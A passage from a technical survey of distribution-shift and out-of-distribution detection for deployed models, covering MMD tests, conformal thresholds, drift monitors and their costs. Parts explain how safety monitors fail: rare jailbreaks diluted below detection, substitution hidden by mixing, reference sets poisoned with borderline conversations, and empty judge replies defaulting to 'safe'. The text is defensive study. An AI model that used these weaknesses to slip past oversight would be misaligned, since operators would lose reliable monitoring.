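MMD²(P, Q) = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y),

where E stands for an average, x and x′ are independent inputs from P, and y and y′ are independent inputs from Q. The formula compares similarity within each source to similarity between them. It uses only the kernel, so nobody needs to compute the features themselves.

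The name comes from an equivalent definition. A kernel also defines a class of smooth functions. MMD is the largest difference between a function's mean over P and its mean over Q, among all functions in this class up to a fixed size.

### Estimating MMD from samples

Suppose the reference set is {0, 1}, the new batch is {2, 3} and the kernel is exp(−(x − y)²/2). Two points have a similarity of 0.607 if they are 1 apart, 0.135 if 2 apart and 0.011 if 3 apart.

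The *biased* estimate averages over all pairs, including each point paired with itself. The average within {0, 1} is (1 + 1 + 0.607 + 0.607)/4 = 0.803, as it is within {2, 3}. The average over the four pairs with one point from each sample is 0.222. The squared MMD is therefore 0.803 + 0.803 − 2 × 0.222, or about 1.16.

The *unbiased* estimate leaves out the self-pairs, which gives 0.607 + 0.607 − 0.444, or about 0.77. It averages zero over repeated samples if the two sources are the same, so it is sometimes negative. The biased estimate is never negative but tends to be too high, especially in small samples.

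Both estimates compare every input with every other. Two samples of 10,000 inputs require about 200 million comparisons. Gretton and colleagues also give a *linear-time* estimate that takes two inputs at a time from each sample, computes

k(x₁, x₂) + k(y₁, y₂) − k(x₁, y₂) − k(x₂, y₁),

and averages the results. This takes only 20,000 comparisons for the same data and can run on a stream of traffic without storing it. The estimate is noisier, so it needs more data to detect the same shift.

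### The permutation test

A squared MMD of 1.16 is hard to interpret without knowing how large the value could be by chance. A *permutation test* estimates this by pooling the two samples and repeatedly splitting them again at random. If both samples came from the same source, the original split's MMD should be no more extreme than the others. The *p-value* is the share of splits whose MMD is at least as large as that of the original split.

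Four points can form two pairs in three ways:

| Split | Squared MMD (biased) |
|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {2, 3} | 1.16 |
| {0, 3} and {1, 2} | 0.57 |
| {0, 2} and {1, 3} | 0.22 |

The original split has the largest value, but it is one of only three, so the p-value is 1/3. Researchers usually declare a shift only if the p-value is below a *significance level* such as 0.05, which limits false alarms to about 5% of tests when nothing has changed. Four points can never give a p-value below 0.05, because the smallest possible is 1/3. With three points in each sample, there are ten splits and the smallest possible p-value is 0.10. With four in each, there are 35 splits and the smallest is about 0.03. Larger samples have too many splits to list, so the test uses a random selection of them, often 1,000.

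The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference. With a characteristic kernel, the power of an MMD test approaches 100% as the samples grow, but no test can guarantee high power at a fixed sample size. Gretton's team show this with a construction that applies to any two-sample test. For example, a new source could pick texts at random, with replacement, from a fixed set of 10,000 drawn from the familiar source. A batch of 100 texts from the new source contains no repeats about 61% of the time, and it then looks exactly like a fresh sample from the familiar source. A guarantee therefore requires some assumption about how the sources differ, as with the learnability theorems for auxiliary classifiers.

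### Finding the inputs responsible

The function that achieves the largest difference in averages, called the *witness function*, gives each input a score. With the sign chosen so that higher means more typical of the new batch, it is proportional to

w(t) = average similarity of t to the new batch − average similarity of t to the reference set.

In the four-point example, w is 0.73 at 3, 0.43 at 2, −0.43 at 1 and −0.73 at 0. It averages 0.58 over the new batch and −0.58 over the reference set, and the difference between these averages is the squared MMD of 1.16.

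The witness function measures how over-represented a kind of input is in the batch, not how unfamiliar it is, so a familiar input can score higher than an unfamiliar one. Suppose a batch of 100 chatbot messages includes 30 refund requests, compared with 10% in the reference set. If refund requests have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0 to everything else, each scores about 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.16. A single bizarre message, with a similarity of 1 to itself and 0 to everything else, scores 1/100, or 0.01.

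An operator who wants a score for unfamiliarity can instead treat each input as a batch of one. Gretton and colleagues describe outlier detection as a special case of this kind. The squared MMD between an input t and the reference set is then

k(t, t) − 2 × (average similarity of t to the reference set) + constant.

MMD can also compare a single input with the reference set. With a Gaussian kernel, a higher squared MMD means the input resembles the reference set less. With the kernel k(x, y) = xᵀΣ⁻¹y, where Σ is the reference set's covariance matrix, the squared MMD equals the squared Mahalanobis distance. Used this way, MMD is another per-input detector, which needs its own alarm threshold and can no longer detect a change in the mix of familiar inputs.

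Rare inputs have little effect on a batch's MMD. If a share ε of the new batch comes from an unfamiliar source R and the rest from the familiar source P, the batch's mean embedding moves only a fraction ε of the way from μ_P to μ_R. This gives

MMD²(P, batch source) = ε² × MMD²(P, R).

When 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, the squared MMD is 1% of what it would be if all of them were. Chance variation in the estimate is roughly inversely proportional to the sample size, so detecting the 10% shift takes about 100 times as many inputs as detecting a complete shift, and detecting a 1% shift takes about 10,000 times as many. A single bad input becomes harder to detect as the batch grows, because its share shrinks.

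Gretton's team make a related point with a dish of mushrooms. One poisonous mushroom makes the dish poisonous, so an average over the dish is a poor way to decide whether to eat it.

### Choosing or learning the kernel

The bandwidth σ can determine whether the test works. In the four-point example, with σ = 0.1, any two different points have a similarity of almost zero, so all three splits have a squared MMD of 1.00 and the p-value is 1. With σ = 100, every pair looks nearly identical, and the squared MMD is approximately the squared difference between the sample means, divided by σ². The test can then barely distinguish {0, 3} from {1, 2}, which have the same mean but different spreads. Gretton and colleagues set σ to the median distance between points in the combined sample, 1.5 in this example, as a compromise between the extremes.

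A single bandwidth may not suit all the data. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two sources whose data form clusters around the same nine centres. In one source every cluster is round, while in the other the clusters are stretched in different directions. A Gaussian kernel measures distance in the same way everywhere, so a test that uses one needs many samples to detect the difference in shape.

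The *deep kernel* that Liu's team propose uses a neural network φ to decide which differences matter:

k(x, y) = [ (1 − ε) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε ] × q(x, y).

Both κ and q are simple kernels, such as Gaussians. κ compares the network's features and q compares the original inputs, so the combined kernel stays somewhat sensitive to differences that the network discards. Here ε is a small constant, unrelated to the share of unfamiliar inputs above.

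The team train the network and the bandwidths to maximise the squared MMD divided by the standard deviation of its estimate, which approximately maximises the test's power for large samples. Maximising MMD alone would favour kernels that give large but noisy estimates. Because a flexible network can find accidental differences between any two samples, they train the kernel on one part of the data and run the permutation test on the rest. In their experiments on simulated data, particle physics and images, deep kernels had higher power than simple ones.

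The approach is closely related to auxiliary classifiers. One way to compare two samples is to train a classifier to tell them apart and check whether its accuracy on new data is better than chance. Liu and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to an MMD test with a particular kernel, for which

MMD = | accuracy − ½ |.

A classifier with 70% accuracy on equal-sized samples thus corresponds to an MMD of 0.2. Accuracy doesn't measure how confident the classifier is about each input. In the team's experiments, kernels trained directly for statistical power made better use of the data.

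For language models, the kernel usually compares summaries of the texts, such as their averaged hidden states. Even with a characteristic kernel, MMD cannot detect a difference that the summary removes. MMD on averaged vectors would fail on the two-token texts from Hofmann's team, whose averages are almost identical, just as Mahalanobis distance does.

### Detecting a shift and checking whether it does harm

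In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared MMD with other ways of detecting shifts in small images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. They altered the test set by adding noise, rotating and zooming images, removing examples of one class, or making adversarial changes. They varied the strength of these alterations and the share of images affected (10%, 50% or 100%). Most methods first reduced each image to a shorter list of numbers, while the simplest worked on the raw pixels. All tested for a difference at a significance level of 0.05.

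The table gives the share of shifts that four of the methods detected, by number of new images. The team ran MMD on at most 1,000 images because of the computation it requires.

| Method | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tests on each of a classifier's class probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on features from an untrained network | 20% | 43% | 61% | – |
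| MMD on raw pixels | 14% | 28% | 55% | – |
| Classifier trained to tell new images from old | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best method overall compared the distribution of each class probability separately, ignoring relationships between them. It used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test for comparing distributions of a single variable, with a stricter threshold to account for running several tests. MMD on the same probabilities detected only 50% of shifts with 1,000 images. A classifier that an operator already uses can therefore provide a good shift detector with little extra work, although a model that writes text has no comparable short list of classes.

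Shifts that affected few images were hard to detect, as the ε² formula predicts. MMD detected 44% of shifts when 10% of 1,000 images were altered, about the same as the 41% it detected with only 20 images, all altered. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection may be a better choice when only 10% of inputs are anomalous. They also tried to find the images responsible for a shift by checking whose removal would make the p-value rise sharply, but had little success.

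A detected shift may be harmless. The team trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects from one range of angles and tested it on photographs from the opposite side. The shift test correctly found a difference, but the classifier remained accurate. They also found a significant shift between the standard training and test sets of the digit collection, which are supposed to be random samples of the same data. Sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred. This shift did not appear to do any harm either.

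To distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser's team trained a classifier to tell new images from old ones, then checked the main model's accuracy on the images the classifier most confidently identified as new. This requires correct labels, but in their experiments it needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer than labelling the whole batch would. An operator of a language model could similarly have people review the answers to the most unusual prompts in a batch, which would measure errors directly instead of inferring them from the size of the shift.

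Operators can also use a batch test to decide when to retrain a model. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) retrained malware classifiers only when a detector found that incoming programs had changed. With MMD as the detector, the classifiers were about as accurate as those retrained at regular intervals and needed retraining less often. A detector that learned a boundary around familiar programs generally did better. It checked each program individually, then tracked the ratio of programs outside the boundary to those inside.

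Real traffic complicates all of these tests. A permutation test treats inputs as independent, but consecutive messages from one user are usually related. Fifty messages from one person about the same problem are much weaker evidence of a general shift than fifty messages from different people. Rabanser and colleagues leave detecting shifts in such correlated streams to future work.

### Checking which model a service provides

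MMD can also compare outputs. Developers often use a language model through an *API*, a connection to another company's computers, and cannot see whether the company has changed the model. The company might *quantize* the model, which means storing its numbers at lower precision to save money, or replace it with a cheaper one. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tests for such changes by using MMD to compare the API's replies with those of a trusted copy of the model.

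Their kernel counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. "The cat sat" and "The dog sat" match in two positions out of three. The measure is crude, since one extra word at the start of a reply shifts every later word out of position. It is also not characteristic, so two different distributions can have an MMD of zero. But it is fast and needed fewer samples than the alternatives the team tried.

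In simulations, the test used 25 prompts that each asked a model to continue a short piece of Wikipedia text. It compared an average of ten replies per prompt from each source. At a significance level of 0.05, its median power was 77.4% against quantized models and models with a *watermark*, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-generated. It was much weaker at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit precision. After a model was fine-tuned on an unrelated subject, with a single pass through 1,000 programming examples, the test detected the change in its Wikipedia continuations more than half the time.

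In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints from nine companies, each serving one of four Llama models. They flagged an endpoint only if its replies differed from those of both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of the model that Meta had released. They flagged eleven, including all four from Perplexity and three from Amazon Bedrock. Each audit cost less than a dollar. In one case, the MMD from Meta's version was 0.03, about the same as the MMD between that Llama model and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

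A large difference in outputs does not necessarily mean lower quality. On a set of programming problems, differences in MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps (R² = 0.392). Some pairs of systems had similarly poor accuracy but a high MMD because they failed in different ways, one writing incorrect code and the other repeating exclamation marks.

Later results were less favourable. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that the test's power stayed below 20% for smaller quantized models and was usually close to 5%, the rate of false alarms. The two teams calculated p-values differently in their main experiments, but this may not explain the difference in results, because Gao's team had found the same trends with both methods.

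Cai's team also simulated a provider that sends only some requests to a quantized model. For larger models, where the test initially worked better, its power fell to about 5% when the quantized model wrote 20% of the replies. Mixing hides the substitution so well because, by the ε² formula, replacing 20% of replies produces only 4% of the squared MMD that replacing all of them would. The test can also raise false alarms, since Cai's team reports that MMD can be large even between copies of the same model because providers run it with different software.

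Developers with access to a model's internals can compare hidden states instead of replies. In *Hopscotch*, Eyceoz, Nayak and colleagues (2025) removed some of a Llama model's attention blocks, the components that pass information between tokens, and used MMD to measure how much the hidden states changed. At one layer, the MMD from the original model was 0.26, and it fell to 0.11 after they rescaled the remaining parts to compensate.

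### Comparing answers across temperatures

*MMD-Flagger* (Mitsuzawa and Garreau, 2025) applies MMD to a single prompt by sampling many answers to it. It is designed to detect hallucinations, which are fluent answers that are factually wrong. Like semantic entropy, the method assumes that wrong answers are less stable than right ones.

The method varies the *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. At each of ten temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0, the model generates five new answers, and MMD measures how far these are from the answer under test. If the tested answer is correct, the distance should stay fairly flat or rise steadily as the temperature increases. If it is wrong, the distance should fall sharply and then rise again, forming a U-shaped curve. The basic score adds the depths of the dip measured from its left and right sides. An ensemble version combines several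 kinds of features, including word vectors and attention patterns, and scores how uneven each curve is.

The researchers tested the method on MUCH, a multilingual collection of questions with labelled hallucinations. The table gives AUROCs for three models. The single-feature column shows the best result from 14 combinations of features and kernels.

| Model | Ensemble | Best single-feature version | Best rival method |
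|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.624 | 0.622 | 0.549 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.516 | 0.637 | 0.569 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.754 | 0.742 | 0.579 |

The ensemble beat the rival methods on two of the three models but was close to chance on Llama-3.2-3B. Choosing the best single feature after seeing the results exaggerates the performance an operator could expect. For example, the feature and kernel that scored 0.742 on Gemma scored 0.480 on Llama-3.2-3B, slightly worse than chance.

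MMD-Flagger did much worse on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. With answers from a Mistral model, its best version had an AUROC of 0.587. Kernel language entropy, which measures how much the sampled answers differ in meaning, reached 0.828 using the same samples. Kernel language entropy had scored only 0.484, 0.422 and 0.568 on the three MUCH models, so the ranking of the methods depends heavily on the questions and models.

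One error shows how the U-shape assumption can fail. Asked which Glasgow group released the single "All Fall Down" in 1985, the model wrongly answered "the Jesus and Mary Chain". It nearly always repeated this answer at the lowest temperature and named a growing variety of other bands at higher temperatures. The distance therefore rose steadily, as expected for a correct answer, and MMD-Flagger did not flag the mistake. Kernel language entropy did flag it, because the answers varied so much. MMD-Flagger also takes a lot of computation, since it needs 50 extra answers per prompt in the MUCH set-up and 100 in the TriviaQA set-up.

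### Unsafe prompts in a batch

None of these experiments tested whether MMD can detect jailbreaks or other harmful prompts to a language model. The ε² formula suggests that MMD would miss them when they are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, the squared MMD is a millionth of its value for a batch of only harmful prompts, and detection would take roughly a million times as many inputs.

An automated attack that sends many similar prompts should be easier to detect. If it accounts for 20% of an hour's traffic, detection takes only about 25 times as many inputs as it would if every prompt came from the attack. But a product launch or a news story could change the traffic just as much, so someone would have to read the prompts to find the cause.

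## From a score to an alarm: thresholds, false positives and responses

When developers set a threshold from familiar data alone, they have to decide what share of familiar inputs they are willing to flag. That share depends on how the system responds to a flag.

### Setting a threshold from familiar data

The developer sets aside a *calibration set*, a sample of familiar inputs that played no part in building the detector. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a way of comparing each new input x with this set, called a *conformal p-value*:

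p(x) = (1 + number of calibration inputs that score at least as high as x) / (n + 1),

where n is the size of the calibration set. The detector flags x if p(x) is no higher than a chosen level α.

Suppose there are 999 calibration conversations and α is 1%. The detector flags a new conversation if at most nine of the 999 score as high or higher, which puts it in the top ten of 1,000. If the new conversation comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places, so the probability of a false alarm is 10/1,000, or 1%. Ties can only lower this figure. The argument works for any score, including perplexity, Mahalanobis distance or a classifier's logit. But it does not guarantee any level of recall, and even a detector that assigned scores at random would meet the same limit on false alarms.

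With n calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a 1% false alarm rate requires at least 99 inputs and a 0.1% rate requires at least 999.

The bound also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, while an operator has only one. With 1,600 calibration inputs and a 1% target, about 3% of calibration sets would give an actual false alarm rate above 1.5%. The relative error is roughly proportional to 1/√(nα), where n is the number of calibration inputs and α is the target rate, so a 0.1% target needs ten times as many inputs as a 1% target for the same relative precision. Bates and colleagues offer a correction that raises the p-values enough that the bound holds for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 calibration inputs, it raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, so the detector flags fewer inputs and misses more outliers.

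Sharing a calibration set causes a further problem when an operator combines p-values to test a whole batch. An unlucky calibration set shifts every p-value in the same direction, but Fisher's method, a standard way to combine them, assumes they are independent. If a large batch has three times as many inputs as the calibration set, a Fisher test designed for a 5% false alarm rate would raise false alarms 20.5% of the time.

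### When traffic changes

The ranking argument requires *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the calibration inputs and the new input is equally likely. Independent draws from one source meet this condition, but today's conversations are not exchangeable with last month's if users have started asking for different things.

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare a safety classifier's latest 100 scores with a fixed reference sample. When Leong replaced a uniform stream of harmless prompts with a harmless mixture of chat, code, creative writing and longer conversations, the monitor's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. Creative writing was the main cause of the false alarms,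 even though Leong had already removed the 62% of creative prompts that the classifier wrongly scored as unsafe.

One possible remedy gives more weight to calibration inputs that resemble the new traffic. The weights come from a second classifier, trained to tell calibration inputs from new ones. For three of the four safety classifiers that Leong tested, this second classifier separated the hidden states perfectly and gave every calibration input the minimum weight, which made the weighting useless. On a set of jailbreak prompts, compressing the hidden states to 32 numbers raised the share of Llama Guard's prediction sets that contained the correct label from 55.5% to 88.5%, close to the 90% target. The shift in this test was extreme, since every calibration prompt was harmless and every new one was harmful.

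Some developers use the threshold without claiming the guarantee. In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) did this for a robot that reads industrial gauges, because they could not assume exchangeability. They warn that changes in the environment, the operators or the hardware can make old thresholds unsuitable.

They also gave each video a single score, taken from its most anomalous moment, because neighbouring frames are related. The same approach suits a monitor that checks a language model's reply as it is written. Checking a 400-token reply every 20 tokens means 20 checks. If each had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 18% of ordinary replies would trigger at least one. Real checks on one reply overlap, so the figure would be lower. Calibrating the threshold on the highest score in each ordinary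 reply sets the false-alarm rate per reply directly.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Even with a low false positive rate, most of a detector's alarms can be false if unsafe conversations are rare. Suppose a service handles one million conversations, of which 100 are unsafe. A detector with 45% recall and a 1% false positive rate would correctly flag about 45 unsafe conversations and wrongly flag about 10,000 safe ones.

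| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Safe | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,044 | 989,956 | 1,000,000 |

Only 45 of the 10,044 flags are true cases, or about one in 223. Perfect recall would improve this only to about one in 101. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% while keeping recall at 45% would make nearly one flag in three a true case, but raising the threshold to do so would normally reduce recall too.

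An operator can try to control the share of false alarms directly. Bates and colleagues prove that conformal p-values work with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flags that fall on familiar inputs. To keep this rate at or below α for m inputs, the procedure flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values, where k is the largest number for which the kth smallest p-value is at most αk/m. To flag 90 of the million conversations with α set to 50%, the 90th smallest p-value must be at most 0.5 × 90/1,000,000, or 0.000045. A p-value that small requires more than 22,000 calibration conversations.

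This procedure limits flags on familiar inputs, not on harmless ones, so a harmless but unfamiliar conversation counts as a correct discovery.

### Adding a second stage

A second stage can apply a slower, more accurate check to only the flagged conversations. In one of Leong's tests, the small language model gpt-4o-mini flagged 83.7% of 49 adversarial prompts and 0.7% of 1,000 harmless ones. If it had the same rates on the 10,044 flagged conversations above, it would flag about 38 true cases and 70 false alarms, so more than one in three of its flags would be real. Human review at five minutes per conversation would then take 9 hours instead of 837.

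Those rates are probably too optimistic for flagged conversations, which were flagged because they are unusual and which the second model may also misclassify. If it wrongly passed on 10% of the false alarms, reviewers would get about 1,000 of them along with the 38 true cases, and the work would take 87 hours. The 55 unsafe conversations that the detector missed also never reach the second model. An operator can lower the first threshold to catch more of them, but the second model would then have to run more often.

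A reasoning model used as the second stage can fail without an obvious error. When replies were limited to 16 tokens, OpenAI's o3 gave no valid score for any of 100 prompts because its hidden reasoning used up the limit. The software then recorded each empty reply as a default score. Leong found that o3 needed about 46 tokens to return a valid score for half of the harmless prompts, and about 117 for half of a set of harmful prompts with attack strings attached. If the default means "safe", a tight limit would clear these conversations without review, so the system should treat an empty reply as a failed check.

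### Choosing a response

The best threshold depends on what happens after a flag.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Result of a correct flag |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain or refuse | The user loses a useful answer | The system withholds a bad answer |
| Ask a question | The user spends another turn | The user may supply a missing detail, but a malicious user can lie |
| Route to a stronger model | More computation and delay | The answer may improve, but a stronger model may also be better at carrying out a harmful request |
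| Send to human review | Staff time, delay and some loss of privacy | A person can stop the reply if the system holds it back, or act afterwards if not |
| Log only | Storage, and some loss of privacy | The operator gets evidence for later, but the reply still goes out |

Refusal needs a high threshold, which misses more cases but blocks fewer ordinary users. In the example above, refusing every flagged conversation would block 222 safe ones for each unsafe one. That might be acceptable for a service that controls dangerous equipment, but not for a general assistant. Logging can use a much lower threshold because false alarms matter less, though it does nothing to prevent immediate harm. The thresholds for asking and rerouting fall between these two, and the threshold for human review depends on how many cases the staff can read.

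A system can also combine responses. It might log conversations with a p-value of at most 5%, reroute those with at most 1% and refuse those with at most 0.01%. Among a million familiar conversations, about 50,000 would meet the first threshold, 10,000 the second and 100 the third.

An OOD flag does not identify what is wrong, so it is hard to choose the right response automatically. To address this, Ho and colleagues trained one model on successful gauge readings and another on known kinds of failure, each with its own threshold. If only the success model flags a video, the robot treats it as a known failure and can take a suitable corrective action. If both models flag it, the robot treats it as an anomaly. A language-model service could similarly pair an OOD detector with a guard model, and reserve human review for conversations that are unfamiliar but match no known harm.

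### Keeping the reference set up to date

Adding reviewed false alarms to the reference set can improve the detector by lowering the scores of similar inputs, as happened with the 20 Swahili conversations in the test by Feng's team. Because the scores change, the operator needs to set the threshold again and should use a fresh random sample of harmless traffic to do so. A sample made up mainly of reviewed false alarms would contain too many high scores, and the threshold would be too high.

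Harmful inputs can also enter the reference set by mistake. If 20 examples are enough to make a language look familiar, a similar number of jailbreaks might do the same for a style of attack. Even a few bad examples in the calibration set can raise the threshold. With 999 calibration inputs and a 1% target, if the ten highest scores come from undetected outliers, the detector won't flag any input that scores below all ten.

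*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) measured this effect on six collections of unfamiliar images. The table gives average results when 5% of the calibration images were outliers and the target false alarm rate was 1%.

| Treatment of the calibration set | Outliers caught, relative to no cleaning | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
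| No cleaning | 1.00 | 0.4% |
| Remove every outlier (not possible in practice) | 1.96 | 0.9% |
| Remove the highest-scoring 5% | 4.16 | 3.6% |
| Label the 50 highest-scoring images and remove only the outliers | 1.79 | 0.8% |

Contamination roughly halved the number of outliers caught. Deleting every suspicious image also removed familiar images that happened to be unusual, which lowered the threshold and raised false alarms to more than three times the target. Labelling 50 images recovered most of the lost detections. But labelling 50 random images and using only the familiar ones of those would not have worked, because the smallest possible p-value would then be at least 1/51, or about 2%.

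These results assume that outliers usually score higher than familiar inputs and that nobody chose the outliers to defeat the detector. An attacker who knows that a service adds reviewed conversations to its reference set could submit borderline conversations, hoping that reviewers will approve them.

### Watching for drift

Operators also need to know when the reference set becomes outdated. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as *change-point detection*, in which an alarm sounds the first time a running statistic exceeds a limit. Raising the limit reduces false alarms but delays detection of real changes.

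Leong tested such monitors on streams that switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor raised an alarm after an average of 40 new prompts when it compared the latest 100 scores, and after 46 when it compared the latest 200. MMD on the classifiers' hidden states detected all 120 of the tested shifts in the first full window of 100 new prompts, with false alarm rates between 0% and 10%.

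Small changes took longer to detect. In a simulation, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor reached 80% detection only when at least 20% of the inputs came from the new source. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, needed only 4%, but took about 930 inputs to detect the change. Its reliability on mixed harmless traffic is unclear, since one run produced false alarms on every stream and another on 6.6% of streams.

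Updating the reference data automatically can hide the change that a monitor is meant to find. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes a monitor that ranks each input against all earlier ones. After a change, the new inputs first receive unusual ranks, but the ranks return to normal as those inputs build up in the comparison data. Leong nevertheless recommends a rolling reference window for long deployments, because a fixed one will eventually raise alarms about harmless drift. An operator could keep both, using the fixed window to measure total change and the rolling one to detect sudden shifts.

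P-values can also miss a change from the start. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows that even a drastic change in the data can leave them evenly distributed, exactly as they would be without any change.

### Running costs

Detectors that reuse the main model's hidden states add little computation, but those that run separate embedding models add more. *Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) describes T3, a detector that uses three embedding models and is integrated into vLLM, a widely used engine for running language models. T3 checks replies about every 20 tokens while the main model keeps generating text, and stops any reply it flags.

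On an Nvidia H200 processor, T3 increased the time to answer 500 prompts by 1.5%, from 6.34 to 6.44 seconds, and the time to answer 5,000 prompts by 6%, from 38.01 to 40.29 seconds. The main model was OPT-125M, which has 125 million parameters, far fewer than the detector's embedding models. A larger main model would generate text more slowly, so the checks might add a smaller percentage, but the larger model would also leave less spare capacity on a shared processor. The test measured total running time, not the delay for each user.

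Ganguly and colleagues also timed checks on finished replies, in batches of 8 to 64:

| Detector or guard model | Time per batch |
|---|---|
| DuoGuard | 41–108 ms |
| T3 | 60–156 ms |
| PolyGuard | 256–374 ms |
| Llama Guard (batches of up to 32) | 677–2,676 ms |
| MD-Judge | 1,105–1,524 ms |

Even a 1% false positive rate produces about 10,000 false alarms per million conversations, so for a detector as fast as T3, human review could easily cost more than computation.

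### Documented use in production

Little is public about OOD detectors in commercial language-model services. Well-known safety tools such as OpenAI's moderation service and Meta's Llama Guard are guard models, not OOD detectors. The vLLM test shows that an OOD detector can run inside a serving engine, but the test was a benchmark without live users. Leong likewise used constructed streams and tested the monitor and the threshold adjustments separately. Ho and colleagues ran their detector live on a Boston Dynamics Spot robot, but it checks camera images, not text.

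## Whether unfamiliar inputs are the ones models get wrong

An operator who withholds answers to unfamiliar inputs is usually trying to avoid wrong answers. This relies on an argument with two premises:

1. Models make more mistakes on unfamiliar inputs.
2. A high OOD score indicates that an input is unfamiliar.

The conclusion is that inputs with high scores are more likely to get wrong answers.

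Even if a model makes more errors on unfamiliar inputs on average, and a detector tends to flag unfamiliar inputs, the flagged inputs may not have a higher error rate than the rest. Suppose a service receives 9,000 familiar messages, and its model gets 10% of them wrong. It also receives 1,000 unfamiliar messages. Of these, 600 have an odd format, and the model still gets only 10% wrong. The other 400 are about a new subject, and it gets 70% wrong. The error rate on unfamiliar messages is then 34%. A detector that flags only the odd format catches 60% of the unfamiliar messages with no false positives, yet the model gets only 10% of the flagged messages wrong, compared with 12.6% of the rest. Showing that a detector's scores predict errors therefore requires direct evidence.

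### Whether models fail more on unfamiliar inputs

Models often do worse on unfamiliar inputs. When Ren and colleagues asked people to rate the BBC summariser's output out of 5, the average fell from 3.5 for BBC articles to 3.1 for CNN and Daily Mail articles, 2.3 for Reddit stories and 1.9 for chats. The pattern was weaker for their translation model. Of nine unfamiliar collections, it translated five worse than held-out sentences from its training source, two about equally well and two better, including the legal texts. It did worst on the Koran, with a BLEURT score of 0.491 against 0.674 for the held-out sentences.

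Models sometimes get familiar inputs wrong and unfamiliar ones right. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of each from a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. The network misclassified an ordinary test photograph of a frog, but recognised a cat in a photograph brightened so much that the network's accuracy on such images was only 37.9%. With milder brightening, accuracy was 80.4%, compared with 93.7% on the original photographs. A detector that flagged every mildly brightened image would discard about four correct answers for every error it caught.

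Seegmiller and Preum, who measured how user prompts differ by time and place, also tested whether these differences affect a model's replies. They used 27 training sets, each with prompts from one period, place or group of users, paired with replies from OpenAI models. They grouped users by how early they had started using the service and how often they sent prompts. They fine-tuned three pretrained models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on each set, which produced 81 models. In each of 192 settings, they gave one of these models 100 prompts from a different period, place or group. GPT-4o then compared that model's replies with those of the same pretrained model fine-tuned on prompts from the test source.

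| What differed | Overlap of prompts (MAUVE) | Comparisons lost | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The models lost 73% of comparisons on average. A losing reply may still be correct, so this is not a 73% fall in accuracy. The results support the first premise, but the size of a shift can be a poor guide to the harm it does. Prompts from different user groups overlapped more than prompts from different periods, yet the models lost about twice as often in the user-group comparisons. This is possibly because the rival model in the time comparisons had also been trained on earlier prompts, so the two models shared more training data. Within the time comparisons, both the shift and the loss rate tended to grow as the gap between periods lengthened. MAUVE compares whole collections, so these results do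 not show whether the most unusual prompts within a collection got the worst replies.

### Whether a high score means an input is unfamiliar

Li and colleagues examine detectors built on a classifier trained only on familiar data. They argue that Mahalanobis distance measures whether an input's features are unusual and softmax confidence measures how uncertain the classifier's label is, so neither measures whether the input came from a different source.

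In a classifier for aeroplanes, cats and trucks, the features for dogs overlapped with those for cats, so Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. Mahalanobis distance can also fail when the features do distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, because it includes many directions that are irrelevant to the distinction. For four ImageNet classifiers, keeping only the most useful directions raised AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. But finding those directions required examples of the unfamiliar images, and directions chosen for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others.

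Classifiers can be unsure about familiar inputs and confident about unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a classifier may be unsure which one to name. Confidence scores separated these photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, a small network trained to tell cars from trucks confidently labelled dogs as trucks. Across 14 ImageNet models and three collections of unfamiliar images, a softmax threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted an average of 66.5% of unfamiliar ones.

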